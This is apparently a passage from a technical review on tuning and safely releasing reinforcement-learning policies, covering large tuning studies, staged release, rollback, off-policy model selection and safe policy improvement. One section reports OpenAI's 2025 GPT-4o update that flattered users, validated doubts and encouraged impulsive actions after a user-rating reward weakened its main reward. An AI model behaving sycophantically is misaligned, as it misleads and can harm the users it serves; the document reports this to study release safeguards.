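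Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu asked whether good settings are hard to find in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023). They varied 7 to 11 settings in each of three standard algorithms, on tasks that ranged from small control problems to simulated robots. Almost every setting mattered. In 113 of 126 cases, the median score was at least 20% lower at a setting's worst value than at its best. But performance mostly fell gradually on either side of the best value, and the settings rarely interacted, which makes a search much easier.

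Eimer and colleagues also tried automated search tools, including DEHB, which gives many configurations a short trial and trains only the promising ones for longer. On three video games, DEHB's settings after 16 training runs ranked slightly ahead of the published hand-tuned ones, which had taken 810 runs. They were writing about research practice and did not compare tuning with formal guarantees, but their conclusion that it should be possible to tune reinforcement learning as well as any other kind of machine learning supports the engineering view.

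The main difficulty they found was chance. In one test, where lower scores were better, the settings DEHB chose averaged 71 with the random seed used for tuning (a seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices). With new seeds, they averaged 341. When DEHB tuned on five seeds instead of one, the score with new seeds was even worse, at 465. As in the insulin study, the best of many noisy results was often just a lucky one. Eimer and colleagues therefore recommend testing the chosen settings on seeds not used in the search.

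How much tuning matters depends on the task. *Enhancing Tactile-based Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* (2025) ran 21 searches of 20 completed trials each and found every experiment highly sensitive to both settings and seeds. *SoK* (2026), which examines pitfalls of reinforcement learning in cybersecurity, trained 20 agents per configuration with PPO. Changing a single setting from the software library's default drastically changed performance, although two of the altered versions were still improving when training stopped. But *Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026) varied PPO's clipping range from 0.01 to 100 on a pole-balancing task and found no value substantially better than the default of 0.2.

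### The JumpStart study

The largest body of evidence comes from batch reinforcement learning. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, using nearly one million GPU hours. Half the datasets came from robot-control and navigation tasks with continuous actions, and half from Atari games. Some algorithms learn from rewards, while others mainly imitate the logged actions. For most algorithm-dataset pairs, the researchers tried about 200 configurations and ran each resulting policy for 100 episodes.

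They scaled the returns so that different tasks could be compared:

score = (policy's return − random policy's return) / (average return in the dataset − random policy's return)

A score of 0 matches the average return of a policy that acts at random, and a score of 1 matches the average return in the data. If a random policy earns 100 and the data average 500, a new policy that earns 480 scores 0.95.

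Omi and colleagues compared three ways of choosing settings for six of the algorithms, on 25 environments and 140 pairs of algorithm and environment. The first used the defaults of a popular software library. The second transferred settings from other environments, using the median value of each setting among the best 10% of configurations there. The third was full tuning on the environment itself, scored as the average of the best quarter of configurations.

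| Settings | Interquartile mean | Average shortfall from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Library defaults | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Transferred defaults | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Full tuning | 0.93 | 0.27 |

The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the scores. Transferred defaults achieved half of the gain from full tuning without any trials in the new environment. This strongly supports the engineering view, because an engineer can copy a better default without further tuning.

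Scores also varied more between hyperparameter configurations than between random seeds in 92% of 731 pairs of algorithm and dataset, or 83% after the researchers removed outlying configurations. Among the best quarter of configurations, the two kinds of variation were about equal. Repeating one configuration with many seeds shows how reliable it is, but not whether a much better one exists.

A search doesn't always need all 200 trials. On the continuous tasks, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50, but on Atari the best score kept rising throughout the search.

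### Which settings mattered

Most algorithms were sensitive mainly to one to three settings. On Atari, the learning rate had the strongest association with performance for all five algorithms tested. On the continuous tasks, the most important setting was the discount factor for one algorithm, the number of hidden units for another and the learning rate for two more. For ReBRAC, which penalises departures from the logged actions, it was the strength of that penalty, so even a method designed to stay close to the data needs tuning.

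The most important setting also changed between datasets for the same algorithm. ACT, which predicts short sequences of actions, was most sensitive to the learning rate overall, but on several datasets the number of actions it carried out before predicting again mattered more. An engineer who tunes only the learning rate can therefore miss the setting that matters most for their dataset.

Other studies found similar differences between tasks. *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (2026) found that the learning rate and discount factor were the most influential of the settings its algorithms shared. Both mattered a lot for a running robot but little for balancing a pendulum. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), Nolle, Cusack and colleagues tuned PPO to park a simulated car in a perpendicular space.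 With the same settings, the agent had a 100% success rate in diagonal spaces but failed at parallel parking. Even after the researchers changed the reward to suit parallel parking, the agent needed different learning rates, larger batches and longer training to do about as well.

When the task stays the same and only the scale changes, small experiments can replace a full search at the larger scale. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, searched for the best learning rate and batch size in short runs on two video games, then used a formula to predict the best values for runs with ten times as much computation. The predicted settings scored 32.0 on one game and 63.5 on the other, compared with 32.3 and 64.8 for the best settings found by a full search.

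Predicting the average return, an estimate of J, worked much less well. The researchers did better at predicting how often one agent would outscore another, but at 100 times the computation their formula still overestimated the agents' strength. Small runs can therefore suggest good settings for a large run without showing whether its policy will beat the baseline. Zheng and colleagues also doubt that a single law holds for every environment.

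### Tuned policies compared with the data

In the JumpStart comparison, the interquartile mean was slightly below 1 even after full tuning, so the typical tuned policy was a little worse than whatever had produced the data. The interquartile mean excludes the worst quarter of results, which contains the largest regressions. The average shortfall includes them and counts any score above 1 as zero shortfall. It was 0.27, which shows that some tuned policies fell far short of 1.

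Individual datasets differ widely. The following table covers the 52 Atari games that remained after the researchers excluded a few unusable datasets.

| Algorithm | Interquartile mean | Games with a score below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the better episodes (BCP) | 0.99 | 23 |
| Imitation of all episodes (BC) | 0.95 | 26 |
| Conservative Q-learning (CQL) | 0.91 | 27 |
| Decision Transformer (DT) | 0.84 | 40 |
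| Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) | 0.05 | 48 |

Of the 260 algorithm-game pairs, 164 scored below 1. Some of the shortfalls are small enough to be noise, but in 19 of the 52 games none of the five algorithms reached 1. The two simplest methods, which only imitate, had the best averages.

On the continuous tasks, ACT had the best overall results but scored below 1 on 27 of 57 datasets. It scored at most 0.61 on each of the eight mazes where the agent controls a single moving point, but 2.9 on one kitchen task.

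A score below 1 isn't always a regression, because some datasets mix several sources and their average return may differ from the performance of the policy an engineer wants to replace. Each score is an average over the best quarter of configurations, so the single best configuration may have done better. Even so, the results show that careful tuning alone often fails to produce a policy as good as the one behind the data.

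Testing would have prevented most of the harm, because an engineer who saw a score of 0.8 would keep the old policy. But Omi and colleagues could measure these scores only because they could run every policy in the environment the data came from. Testing 200 configurations for 100 episodes each takes 20,000 episodes for each pair of algorithm and dataset. If an episode were one day of insulin treatment, this would take 55 years, and a search with only 25 configurations would take almost seven. Many of the policies tried would also be bad.

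These trials are easy to run in a simulator and harm nobody, so the case for tuning is strongest where a good simulator exists, as it did for the heat pump that Manjavacas and colleagues tuned before installation. Without one, engineers have to choose settings from the log, and researchers dispute how well that works.

### Staged release

A simulator can be wrong, so careful engineers add further checks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends starting with tests on scenarios held back from training, then running stress tests in a simulator and a replay in a detailed digital copy of the system. The new policy then runs in shadow mode, recording what it would do while the old policy remains in control. If that goes well, the new policy takes over a small part of the system (a canary release). Engineers release it fully only after they have tested the monitoring and the means of restoring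 the old policy.

Shadow mode is safe, but it shows only where the two policies disagree. Like a log, it can't show what would have happened if the new policy had acted.

A canary release does provide that evidence, and quickly if there are enough users. Suppose the new policy's average return is lower than the old one's by a tenth of the standard deviation of returns across episodes. A one-sided test at the 5% level then needs about 1,240 episodes under each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. A website with many users can collect these in minutes, but a single patient with one episode a day would take almost seven years to provide the episodes for both policies.

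Companies that use reinforcement learning in their products already work this way. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, they restrict the learner to a narrow part of a larger system, which limits the damage it can do, and try new versions on a small share of live traffic. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, retrains its Composer model on users' interactions and can release a new version about every five hours. The company acknowledges that an update may be worse than the previous version in unexpected ways, so it runs tests before each release.

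Canary releases are less reliable when conditions are changing. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that they are standard practice for software, but few researchers have formally studied them for models whose data drift over time. With such models, conditions shift while the new version is being compared with the old one, and the drift may have corrupted the new version itself. For example, a heating policy that does well in a mild week may fail in a cold one.

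### Rolling back a failed update

*Ctrl-Z* (Dasagi, Bruce and colleagues, 2019) automates rollback during training. It trains an agent for 30 episodes, then runs it for another 20 without changing it. It compares each of those 20 returns with each of the 20 returns from every saved earlier version, which gives 400 pairs per version. If the current policy has the higher return in fewer than 10% of the pairs, it restores the earlier version that beat the current one most clearly.

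They tested this on six simulated robots. With DDPG, an algorithm known to be sensitive to its settings, they doubled the recommended learning rate. When the agent's performance dropped, it recovered quickly with rollback but took a long time without it. They then set every hyperparameter to a random value between 50% and 150% of the recommended one. Rollback improved DDPG on five of the six robots and did not worsen TD3, a more stable algorithm.

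The 10% threshold catches collapses rather than small regressions. If returns are roughly normal and equally variable, a policy wins 10% of pairs when its average return is about 1.8 standard deviations below the earlier version's. A policy that is one standard deviation worse wins about 24%, so it would usually stay in use. A higher threshold would catch smaller losses but also reject more good updates by chance.

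Rollback also detects harm only after it has happened. A dangerous insulin policy would have to treat a patient for 20 days before this test could reject it. During training in a simulator, this delay only wastes computing time, but after release, it exposes users to the harm.

### A release that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the language model behind ChatGPT, because it made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

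OpenAI had used most of the safeguards described above. The model did well in offline tests of its abilities and behaviour, and the small number of users who were given it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results.

The release began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a fast rollback left many people with the worse model for several days.

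The cause was the training signal, so a better step size would only have improved the model's performance on the wrong objective. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

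A formal guarantee might not have stopped the release either, because the new model might well have passed if OpenAI had defined performance by users' ratings and preferences. The only warning came from the expert testers, and OpenAI has since said it will block a release over such concerns even when the measured results look good.

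## Whether hyperparameters can be chosen from logged data alone

Without a good simulator or safe real trials, tuning has to score each candidate policy from the log alone. Researchers disagree about whether a log is enough. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls the choice among trained policies an open problem that has held back real-world use. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fellows, Wibault and colleagues, 2025) claims its method tunes everything without any real trials.

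### Real trials behind published results

Batch reinforcement learning by definition excludes interaction with the environment, but researchers used interaction to choose hyperparameters in much of the published work. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) points out that many researchers tune extensively in the target environment without documenting how many trials they ran. Some also search different hyperparameter ranges for different tasks, which in effect makes a new method for each task. A reader can't tell how well such a method would work for an engineer who can run only ten trials, or none.

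Jackson and colleagues propose a protocol that counts the trials used to choose a policy. For each algorithm and dataset, they train 20 policies with settings drawn at random from a fixed range, and run each policy many times to measure its average return. They then simulate an engineer who receives eight of these policies and can run one episode at a time. A bandit algorithm, which divides trials among uncertain options, chooses which policy to run next, favouring those that have done well so far or have had few trials. After each episode, the researchers record the true average return of the policy that currently looks best.

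No algorithm did well on all nine datasets. ReBRAC ranked first for at least one number of trials on five of them, and implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns values only from actions in the log, did so on four. Three algorithms that learn a model of the environment had originally been tuned and tested mainly on simulated walking and running robots. On every other kind of task, they did worse than plain imitation no matter how many trials the engineer had.

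More trials usually led to a better choice, but on some datasets the first few made it worse. Jackson and colleagues trace this to "distractor" policies, which have a lower average return than the best policies but a higher maximum. Suppose one policy earns 0.9 in every episode, while seven others earn 1.0 in 40% of episodes and 0.5 in the rest, for an average of 0.7. If we try the steady policy and one distractor for one episode each, the distractor looks better 40% of the time. If we try all eight for one episode each, at least one distractor looks better than the steady policy 97% of the time. Correcting this mistake takes repeated trials of the same policies.

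### Why held-out data are not enough

Choosing hyperparameters is harder from logged data than in supervised learning, where an engineer can compare image classifiers by counting each one's mistakes on held-out labelled images. A log records only what happened after the actions the old rule took. If the old rule gave a patient 10 units of insulin and a candidate policy would have given 12, the log doesn't show what the patient's blood sugar would have been after 12.

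Value functions can at least be checked for consistency. For a fixed policy π, write Q(s′, π) for the average value of the actions that π takes in state s′. The correct Q(s, a) equals the expected value of r + γQ(s′, π). An obvious test is to compute the gap

Q(s, a) − r − γQ(s′, π)

for every held-out transition, square it and take the average. When outcomes are random, this test can favour the wrong candidate.

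Suppose every run starts in state S. Half the runs then move to state H, which gives a reward of 10, and half move to state L, which gives a reward of 0. Rewards are not discounted.

| Candidate | Value of S | Value of H | Value of L | Average squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 10 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Smoothed | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |

The correct candidate has the worse score. It values S at 5, but the next state is always worth 10 or 0, so the squared gap at S is 25 every time. This randomness is included in the measured error, and a candidate can reduce that error by giving H and L more similar values. Removing the randomness directly would require two independent outcomes of the same action in the same state, which a log of continuous measurements rarely contains. Researchers call this the double-sampling problem.

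### Estimators with hyperparameters of their own

Another approach is to estimate each candidate's performance by off-policy evaluation and rank the candidates. Importance sampling needs little tuning, but its variance can grow exponentially with the number of decisions in an episode.

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) works better for long episodes. It starts from an arbitrary Q, computes the target r + γQ(s′, π) for every logged transition, fits a new Q to the targets, and repeats. The estimate of J(π) is then the average of Q over the starting states, with actions chosen by π. Because FQE evaluates a fixed policy, it never picks the action with the highest estimate, but it still bootstraps and can diverge. Liu and colleagues often saw it diverge on policies trained by conservative Q-learning. The engineer also has to choose FQE's network size, learning rate and number of rounds. A learned simulator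 involves similar choices, and its errors can compound over a long run.

Tom Le Paine and colleagues published the main early study of this approach in 2020. They trained policies with many different settings, scored them with FQE, and proposed testing only the best few in real trials. They found that FQE could be effective for choosing them. But Zhang and Jiang note in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the study left open how to choose FQE's own hyperparameters. Fellows and colleagues add that FQE's estimates were far too high in several domains, and that Paine's team had tuned FQE with real interaction. Liu and colleagues point out the circularity by asking "who tunes their hyperparameters?" about methods used to tune the training algorithm.

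### Tournaments between value functions

Testing the candidate value functions against each other avoids this circularity, because no further function needs fitting. Tengyang Xie and Nan Jiang proposed the first such method, the batch value-function tournament (BVFT), and Zhang and Jiang made it practical in 2021. BVFT is meant to select the candidate closest to the values of the best possible policy, so its targets use the highest-valued next action instead of the action a fixed policy π would take.

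For each pair of candidates, BVFT groups the logged transitions so that each candidate assigns nearly the same value to every transition in a group. It then averages each candidate's targets within each group and compares the average with that candidate's own value. Averaging removes much of the randomness in the targets before the errors are squared. In the example above, the transitions from S form one group with an average target of 5, so the correct candidate's error is zero, while the smoothed candidate's average squared error is about 3.1. A candidate's final score is its largest error across all pairings. With unlimited data that cover every state and action, an exactly correct candidate scores zero and all others score higher.

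The width of the groups is itself a hyperparameter. Wide groups mix different situations, while very narrow ones contain a single transition each and reduce the method to the flawed squared-gap test. Zhang and Jiang try a range of widths and keep the one that gives the lowest score, which worked almost as well as the best fixed width chosen in hindsight.

Zhang and Jiang tested BVFT on five Atari games and four simpler control problems, usually with 50,000 transitions. It nearly always ranked policies better than the squared-gap test, and in some games it needed only a twentieth of the data that FQE needed. Ranking policies by their average predicted value, a common shortcut, did as well as BVFT on some tasks but failed badly on others. BVFT did worse where actions were continuous, because the learned value functions often estimated the values of their own policies poorly. For those tasks,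 Zhang and Jiang re-estimated the values with several versions of FQE and used a variant of BVFT to choose among the results.

Liu and colleagues developed a simpler method, LSTD-Tournament, for choosing among several value estimates for one fixed policy. An engineer could use it to find the best estimate for each candidate policy and then compare the policies. The score of estimate Qᵢ is

maxₖ | average of Qₖ(s, a) × [Qᵢ(s, a) − r − γQᵢ(s′, π)] |,

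where k runs over all the estimates, and the lowest score wins. Because the gap is not squared, random errors of opposite sign cancel. In the example, the correct candidate's gaps at S are +5 and −5, which average to zero, so it scores zero. The smoothed candidate scores 6.25, because its gap of −2.5 at H doesn't cancel.

If the true value function is among m estimates, then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen estimate of J(π) is wrong by at most

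(24V³/σ) √(ln(8m/δ)/n).

Here n is the number of transitions, V is the largest possible return, and σ is small if coverage is poor or two estimates are nearly proportional. Halving this limit takes four times as much data, compared with sixteen times for BVFT. But the limit is very loose. With rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9, fifteen estimates, δ = 0.05 and σ = 1, it takes about 4.5 billion transitions to bring the limit down to 1, a tenth of the largest possible return.

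Liu and colleagues tested the methods on 3,200 transitions from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The candidates were up to fifteen versions of the simulator with different gravity or noise, and in the main tests one of them was the true environment. LSTD-Tournament was reliable throughout, whereas methods that sometimes beat it failed badly in other versions. BVFT mostly behaved like the squared-gap test, possibly because it had too little data to form useful groups. Most methods got worse as coverage fell.

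In practice, the true value function is rarely among the candidates, and candidates trained with similar settings can be almost identical, which makes σ tiny. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, October 2026) addresses both problems. Its method, pairwise Bellman validation (PBV), multiplies the gap by the difference Qᵢ − Qₖ instead of by Qₖ. If Qₖ is correct, this difference is the error of Qᵢ, so the score responds directly to that error. PBV also subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the difference, which stops a very bad Qₖ from spoiling the score of a good Qᵢ.

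PBV's guarantee bounds the error of the chosen estimate relative to the best one available, even if none is correct. The extra error shrinks with more data, except for a component that depends on how inconsistent the best estimate is. The guarantee requires a condition on how the log relates to the policy being evaluated. This condition holds automatically if that policy collected the data, but it can fail if a different policy did, as is usually the case in tuning. A second version avoids the condition by reweighting the log to match the situations the evaluated policy would meet, but the engineer then has to estimate those weights too.

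The following table gives the average error in estimated performance with 3,200 transitions. The Hopper figures are in units of return. The last column covers 220 combinations of robot, dataset and policy from the DeepOPE benchmark, and gives the error as a share of the range between the worst and best policies for each robot.

| Selection method | Hopper | Hopper, poor coverage | DeepOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
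| Squared gap | 6.75 | 12.02 | 73% |
| LSTD-Tournament | 2.46 | 6.50 | 59% |
| PBV | 1.78 | 5.26 | 60% |

Both tournaments clearly beat the squared-gap test. But an error of 60% of the range is large, since someone who knew the range and always guessed its midpoint would never be off by more than 50%. The error may come from the candidates rather than the selection, because all 60 estimates for each DeepOPE policy came from FQE and a tournament can't improve on the best of them.

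### Tuning with a learned model's uncertainty

SOReL, an algorithm from Fellows and colleagues, instead trains several models of the environment on the same log and then trains a policy to do well across all of them. It estimates the policy's performance as the median return in the models, and the spread of returns indicates how far to trust that estimate.

SOReL first tunes the models using what Fellows and colleagues call the posterior information loss, which measures how far the models' predictions are from the true environment. For a common type of model, this loss is the squared error of the models' average prediction plus the disagreement among the models. Fellows and colleagues look for settings that make the sum small and the two terms roughly equal, because an error much larger than the disagreement means the models make similar but wrong predictions. SOReL then chooses the policy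 learner's settings that give the highest predicted return.

They prove that the policy's expected return falls short of the best possible by at most

2R √(1 − exp(−I/(1 − γ))),

where R is the largest possible shortfall and I is the largest information loss for any policy. With γ = 0.99, I must be below about 0.000025 to limit the shortfall to a tenth of R. At I = 0.01 the limit is larger than R, so it rules nothing out. There is also a gap between the theorem and its use. The theorem measures the models' error in the situations each policy would meet, whereas SOReL measures it on the log. A model can therefore look accurate and still be wrong about actions that the log lacks. Fellows and colleagues accept that poor coverage makes the estimates biased, but expect the models to disagree more in such cases, which would warn the engineer.

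In the researchers' tests, SOReL's estimates were much closer to the true return than FQE's. The average error was 120 for SOReL and 470 for FQE on the HalfCheetah robot, and 70 and 550 on Hopper. The HalfCheetah figures leave out small datasets on which the two terms were out of balance, though an engineer could have seen that imbalance without a real trial. The researchers collected the datasets themselves to give broad coverage, which many real logs lack.

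A companion method, TOReL, uses the same models to choose settings for other algorithms. It uses the predicted return only to rank settings, because those algorithms don't train their policies to cope with errors in the models. Predicted and true returns had a strong, statistically significant correlation in 18 of 28 tuning tasks. Of the ten tasks that allowed a comparison with standard estimators, TOReL achieved such a correlation in six and FQE in four. TOReL's chosen settings did at least as well as those chosen by FQE and three other estimators on all the datasets compared, but the roughly 2,000 experiments were too many to repeat.

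Fellows and colleagues also compared TOReL, which used no samples from the real environment, with the bandit from Jackson and colleagues. To match the settings TOReL chose for ReBRAC, the bandit needed between 5,000 and 36,000 real samples on four tasks, and on a fifth it did not match them within its budget. This is good evidence that a log can replace many real trials in finding good settings.

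### Bus-holding policies from GPS logs

Shen, Bi and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *From Observation to Intervention*, where they trained policies for holding buses at stops on a route in Chengdu, China. They used records in which no buses had been held, and treated unusually long journeys between stops as holds because both delay a bus's arrival at the next stop. The training data came from a simulator fitted to the real route.

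Their main results relied on settings chosen by simulated performance, which isn't possible for a bus company without a good simulator. They therefore tested choosing settings from the log alone, by ranking policies by the average value that each policy's own critic gave at the end of training. Across many settings, this ranking correlated at 0.67 with the ranking by actual return. The policies fell into two groups, one that had learned almost nothing useful and one with good returns, so part of the correlation probably comes from telling failures from successes. Even so, the ranking would help a bus company keep most of the failures off the road.

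The critics' values were less useful as estimates of performance because they were all too low. Shen and colleagues suggest that a company could run the top few policies on different days and keep the best, so their procedure still ends with real trials.

Another experiment by Shen and colleagues shows why the comparison with a baseline matters. They trained policies on data from a hand-written holding rule, and even after a search over settings, the policies performed worse than the rule. Ranking the policies only against each other would still have produced a winner, but would not have shown that it was worse than the rule. They think the rule's data may have covered too few situations and actions.

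### Why the best-looking candidate disappoints

Choosing the highest estimate favours lucky candidates, as it did in the insulin study, and the effect can be large. Suppose the baseline's performance is 0.5 and an engineer has trained twenty candidates, each with a true performance of 0.45. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of 0.1. The highest of twenty such errors averages about 1.87 standard errors, so the best estimate averages

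0.45 + 1.87 × 0.1 ≈ 0.64.

The engineer expects a 27% improvement and gets a 10% loss. Such a result is likely, because the chance that at least one of the twenty estimates exceeds 0.5 is more than 99.9%.

Searching over more candidates makes the problem worse. With 200, as in a typical JumpStart search, the highest estimate would average about 0.72. Lowering the average for twenty candidates to 0.5 would take about fourteen times as much data. Estimates from the same log usually share some of their error, which reduces the effect. If the correlation between any two errors is 0.5, the highest of twenty estimates still averages 0.58.

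If an evaluation method overestimates every candidate policy equally, it still ranks them correctly but can make them look better than the baseline when they are worse. Suppose two policies have true performances of 0.40 and 0.45, both below the baseline's, and FQE overestimates each by 0.3. Their estimates of 0.70 and 0.75 are in the right order, but both are too high. If the baseline collected the data, its own estimate is the average logged return, which doesn't contain this error. The overestimate therefore doesn't cancel out when the candidates are compared with the baseline.

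Ranking candidates is therefore a different task from certifying that the winner beats the baseline. Current methods can often rank candidates moderately well, at least well enough to discard the worst settings and leave a few candidates, but they are much less able to certify the winner. The tournaments bound the error of a value estimate, but only under conditions that are hard to check, and the bounds are too loose for realistic logs. SOReL comes closer to certification, because the true returns in its tests lay within the predicted range once the models were well calibrated. But that range depends on the models being right about actions the log may not contain, and SOReL also picks the policy with the highest predicted return. None of these methods bounds the probability that the chosen policy is worse than the baseline, so an engineer who has tuned from a log still needs to test the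 winner separately, on data not used to choose it.

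## The case for testing every new policy before it replaces the old one

In 2015, Thomas and colleagues introduced High Confidence Policy Improvement, a learning algorithm that tests new policies on separate data. Its guarantee has to hold for every hyperparameter setting, which they require of any safe algorithm.

Nobody can check every setting, so the algorithm uses a statistical test to decide whether a new policy replaces the old one. Any method, well tuned or not, may propose the new policy.

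### From a log to a decision

The user supplies a log of episodes, a minimum acceptable performance and the permitted error probability δ. The minimum is usually the baseline's performance. The algorithm then takes four steps:

1. It puts one fifth of the episodes in a search set and the other four fifths in a test set.
2. It uses the search set to choose a single candidate policy.
3. It reweights the returns in the test set by importance sampling and calculates a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance. This is a number that exceeds the true performance with probability at most δ.
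4. If the bound is at least the minimum, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns No Solution Found, and the baseline stays in use.

Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, the baseline's performance is 0.55 and δ is 0.05. The candidate's reweighted test returns have a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.3. One way to calculate the bound uses Student's t distribution:

L = mean − t × (standard deviation)/√n

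Here n is the number of test returns, and t is a multiplier that depends on δ and n. With 100 test returns, t is 1.66 and L is 0.62 − 1.66 × 0.03, or about 0.57, so the candidate passes. With 25 test returns, t is 1.71 and L is 0.62 − 1.71 × 0.06, or about 0.52, so the engineer keeps the baseline. The estimate is 0.62 in both cases, but 25 returns are too few to rule out luck. In this example, 52 test returns would be just enough, which requires a log of 65 episodes.

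Thomas and colleagues point out that any batch learning algorithm could supply the candidate policy, but they prefer a search that predicts the lower bound the test would produce for each policy it considers. If the predicted bound meets the minimum, the search scores the policy by its estimated performance. Otherwise, it scores the policy by the predicted bound.

Suppose the test set has 100 episodes. Policy A has an estimated performance of 0.70, but its reweighted returns have a standard deviation of 1.2 because the estimate depends mostly on a few heavily weighted episodes. Its predicted bound is 0.50. Policy B has an estimated performance of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so its predicted bound is 0.57. This search chooses B because its predicted bound is higher. An algorithm that picks the highest estimate would choose A, which would probably fail the test.

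When the search set is small, the search tends to find a policy that looks excellent on those few episodes and then fails. Thomas and colleagues' algorithm can reduce this problem by restricting the search to mixtures of the initial policy and a new one. If the initial policy takes an action 40% of the time and the new policy makes up half of the mixture, the mixture takes that action between 20% and 70% of the time. The algorithm sets the new policy's share by cross-validation, repeatedly searching with part of the search set and checking the result on the rest.

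### Why mis-tuning leads to refusals

The algorithm makes a mistake only if the candidate's true performance J(π) is below the minimum, m, while its lower bound L is at least m. In that case L must also exceed J(π). Therefore

Pr(mistake) = Pr(J(π) < m ≤ L) ≤ Pr(L > J(π)) ≤ δ.

The last inequality is the definition of a lower confidence bound. It holds for any candidate the algorithm chose without the test set, whatever step size or network produced it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015), the dissertation that extends this work, therefore calls the algorithm safe "regardless of how the candidate policy" came about.

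Too little exploration in the log also makes refusals more likely, because a few enormous importance weights then make the bound very low. Actions that the behaviour policy never took have a similar effect, because Thomas and colleagues rescale returns so that the worst is zero, and the reweighted average then tends to be too low.

The table below continues the example with 100 test returns and a baseline of 0.55, assuming errors in the average are roughly normal.

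| True performance of the candidate | Chance of passing the test |
|---|---|
| 0.45 | less than one in a million |
| 0.50 | 0.04% |
| 0.54 | 2.3% |
| 0.62 | 75% |
| 0.70 | more than 99.9% |

If poor settings produce candidates that perform at 0.45, practically all of them fail the test and the engineer keeps the baseline. If good settings produce candidates at 0.62, three quarters pass. Tuning still greatly affects the chance of an improvement, but it can't push the chance of a regression above 5%. In this example, the bad candidates with a realistic chance of passing are also only slightly worse than the baseline.

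A policy that has passed the test can still have more than a 5% chance of being worse than the baseline. Thomas gives the example of an algorithm that returns No Solution Found 95% of the time and a bad policy the other 5%. It satisfies the guarantee, but every policy it returns is worse than the baseline. Bad tuning can produce a mild version of this. If every candidate has a true performance of 0.54, only 2.3% of them pass, but all of those are worse than the baseline. For this reason, Thomas dropped the name High Confidence Policy Improvement in the dissertation and called the method safe policy improvement.

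The proof also depends on testing only one candidate. If an algorithm tests two bad policies on the same data and returns whichever passes, its error probability can be as high as 2δ. With twenty bad policies, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 64%. An engineer could compensate by testing each policy at δ/20, but the lower bound in the example would drop from 0.57 to 0.53, and the good candidate would fail too.

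Thomas also tried a simpler procedure, which found the policy with the highest lower bound and tested it on the same log. Its error rates were clearly too high, because the search favours policies that happen to look good on the test data. Splitting the log into a search set and a test set removes this bias without limiting how much anyone can tune. An engineer may compare 200 configurations on the search set, provided that only the winner is tested on the test set.

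### Three ways to calculate the bound

Thomas and colleagues compared three lower bounds. The strictest uses a concentration inequality, a theorem that limits how far an average can stray from its true value whatever the shape of the distribution. Their version first replaces any reweighted return X above a threshold c by c itself:

L = average of min(X, c) − 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)) − s√(2 ln(2/δ)/n),

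where s is the standard deviation of the truncated returns. Truncation can only lower the average, so the result is still a valid lower bound. Without it, one huge importance weight could make the bound useless. With 100 returns and c = 50, the first deduction alone is more than 4, although true performance can't exceed 1. The algorithm chooses c by using a twentieth of the returns, which it then leaves out of the bound.

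If no reweighted return in the worked example exceeds 1, setting c = 1 changes none of them. The two deductions are about 0.09 and 0.08, so the bound is 0.45 and the candidate fails. The candidate would need roughly 340 test returns to pass, compared with 52 under Student's t.

The t bound is tighter because it assumes the average is normally distributed. This is nearly true for averages over many returns, but it can be badly wrong when there are only a few reweighted returns, since most of these are small and a handful are very large.

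The bootstrap replaces that assumption with resampling. It draws 2,000 new samples from the observed returns, with replacement, and calculates the average of each. The bound is roughly the 100th lowest of these averages, with corrections for bias and skew. This works well if the observed returns resemble the distribution they came from.

Thomas and colleagues checked the error rates on artificial data drawn from a distribution with a long upper tail, like that of reweighted returns. They ran 100,000 trials with samples of 20 to 2,000 values.

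| Bound | Extra assumption | Error rate, with 5% allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration inequality | None | No errors |
| Student's t | The average is normally distributed | Below 5% for small samples, approaching 5% for large ones |
| Bootstrap | The sample resembles its source | About 5% throughout |

Only the concentration inequality gives an exact guarantee. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "semi-safe" if it uses one of the approximate bounds. They defend these bounds by noting that medical researchers routinely rely on the bootstrap. They also point out that every version of the method already assumes an unchanging environment, and that this assumption may be less accurate than the assumption of normality. In a longer version of the simulation in Thomas's dissertation, the bootstrap's error rate was slightly above 5%.

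In mountain car, a control problem with an underpowered car, the choice of bound greatly affected how many episodes were needed to improve the policy. The concentration inequality allowed an improvement after 900 episodes, or 400 with cross-validation, while the approximate methods allowed one after as few as 50. After 5,000 episodes, all three bounds led to an optimal policy.

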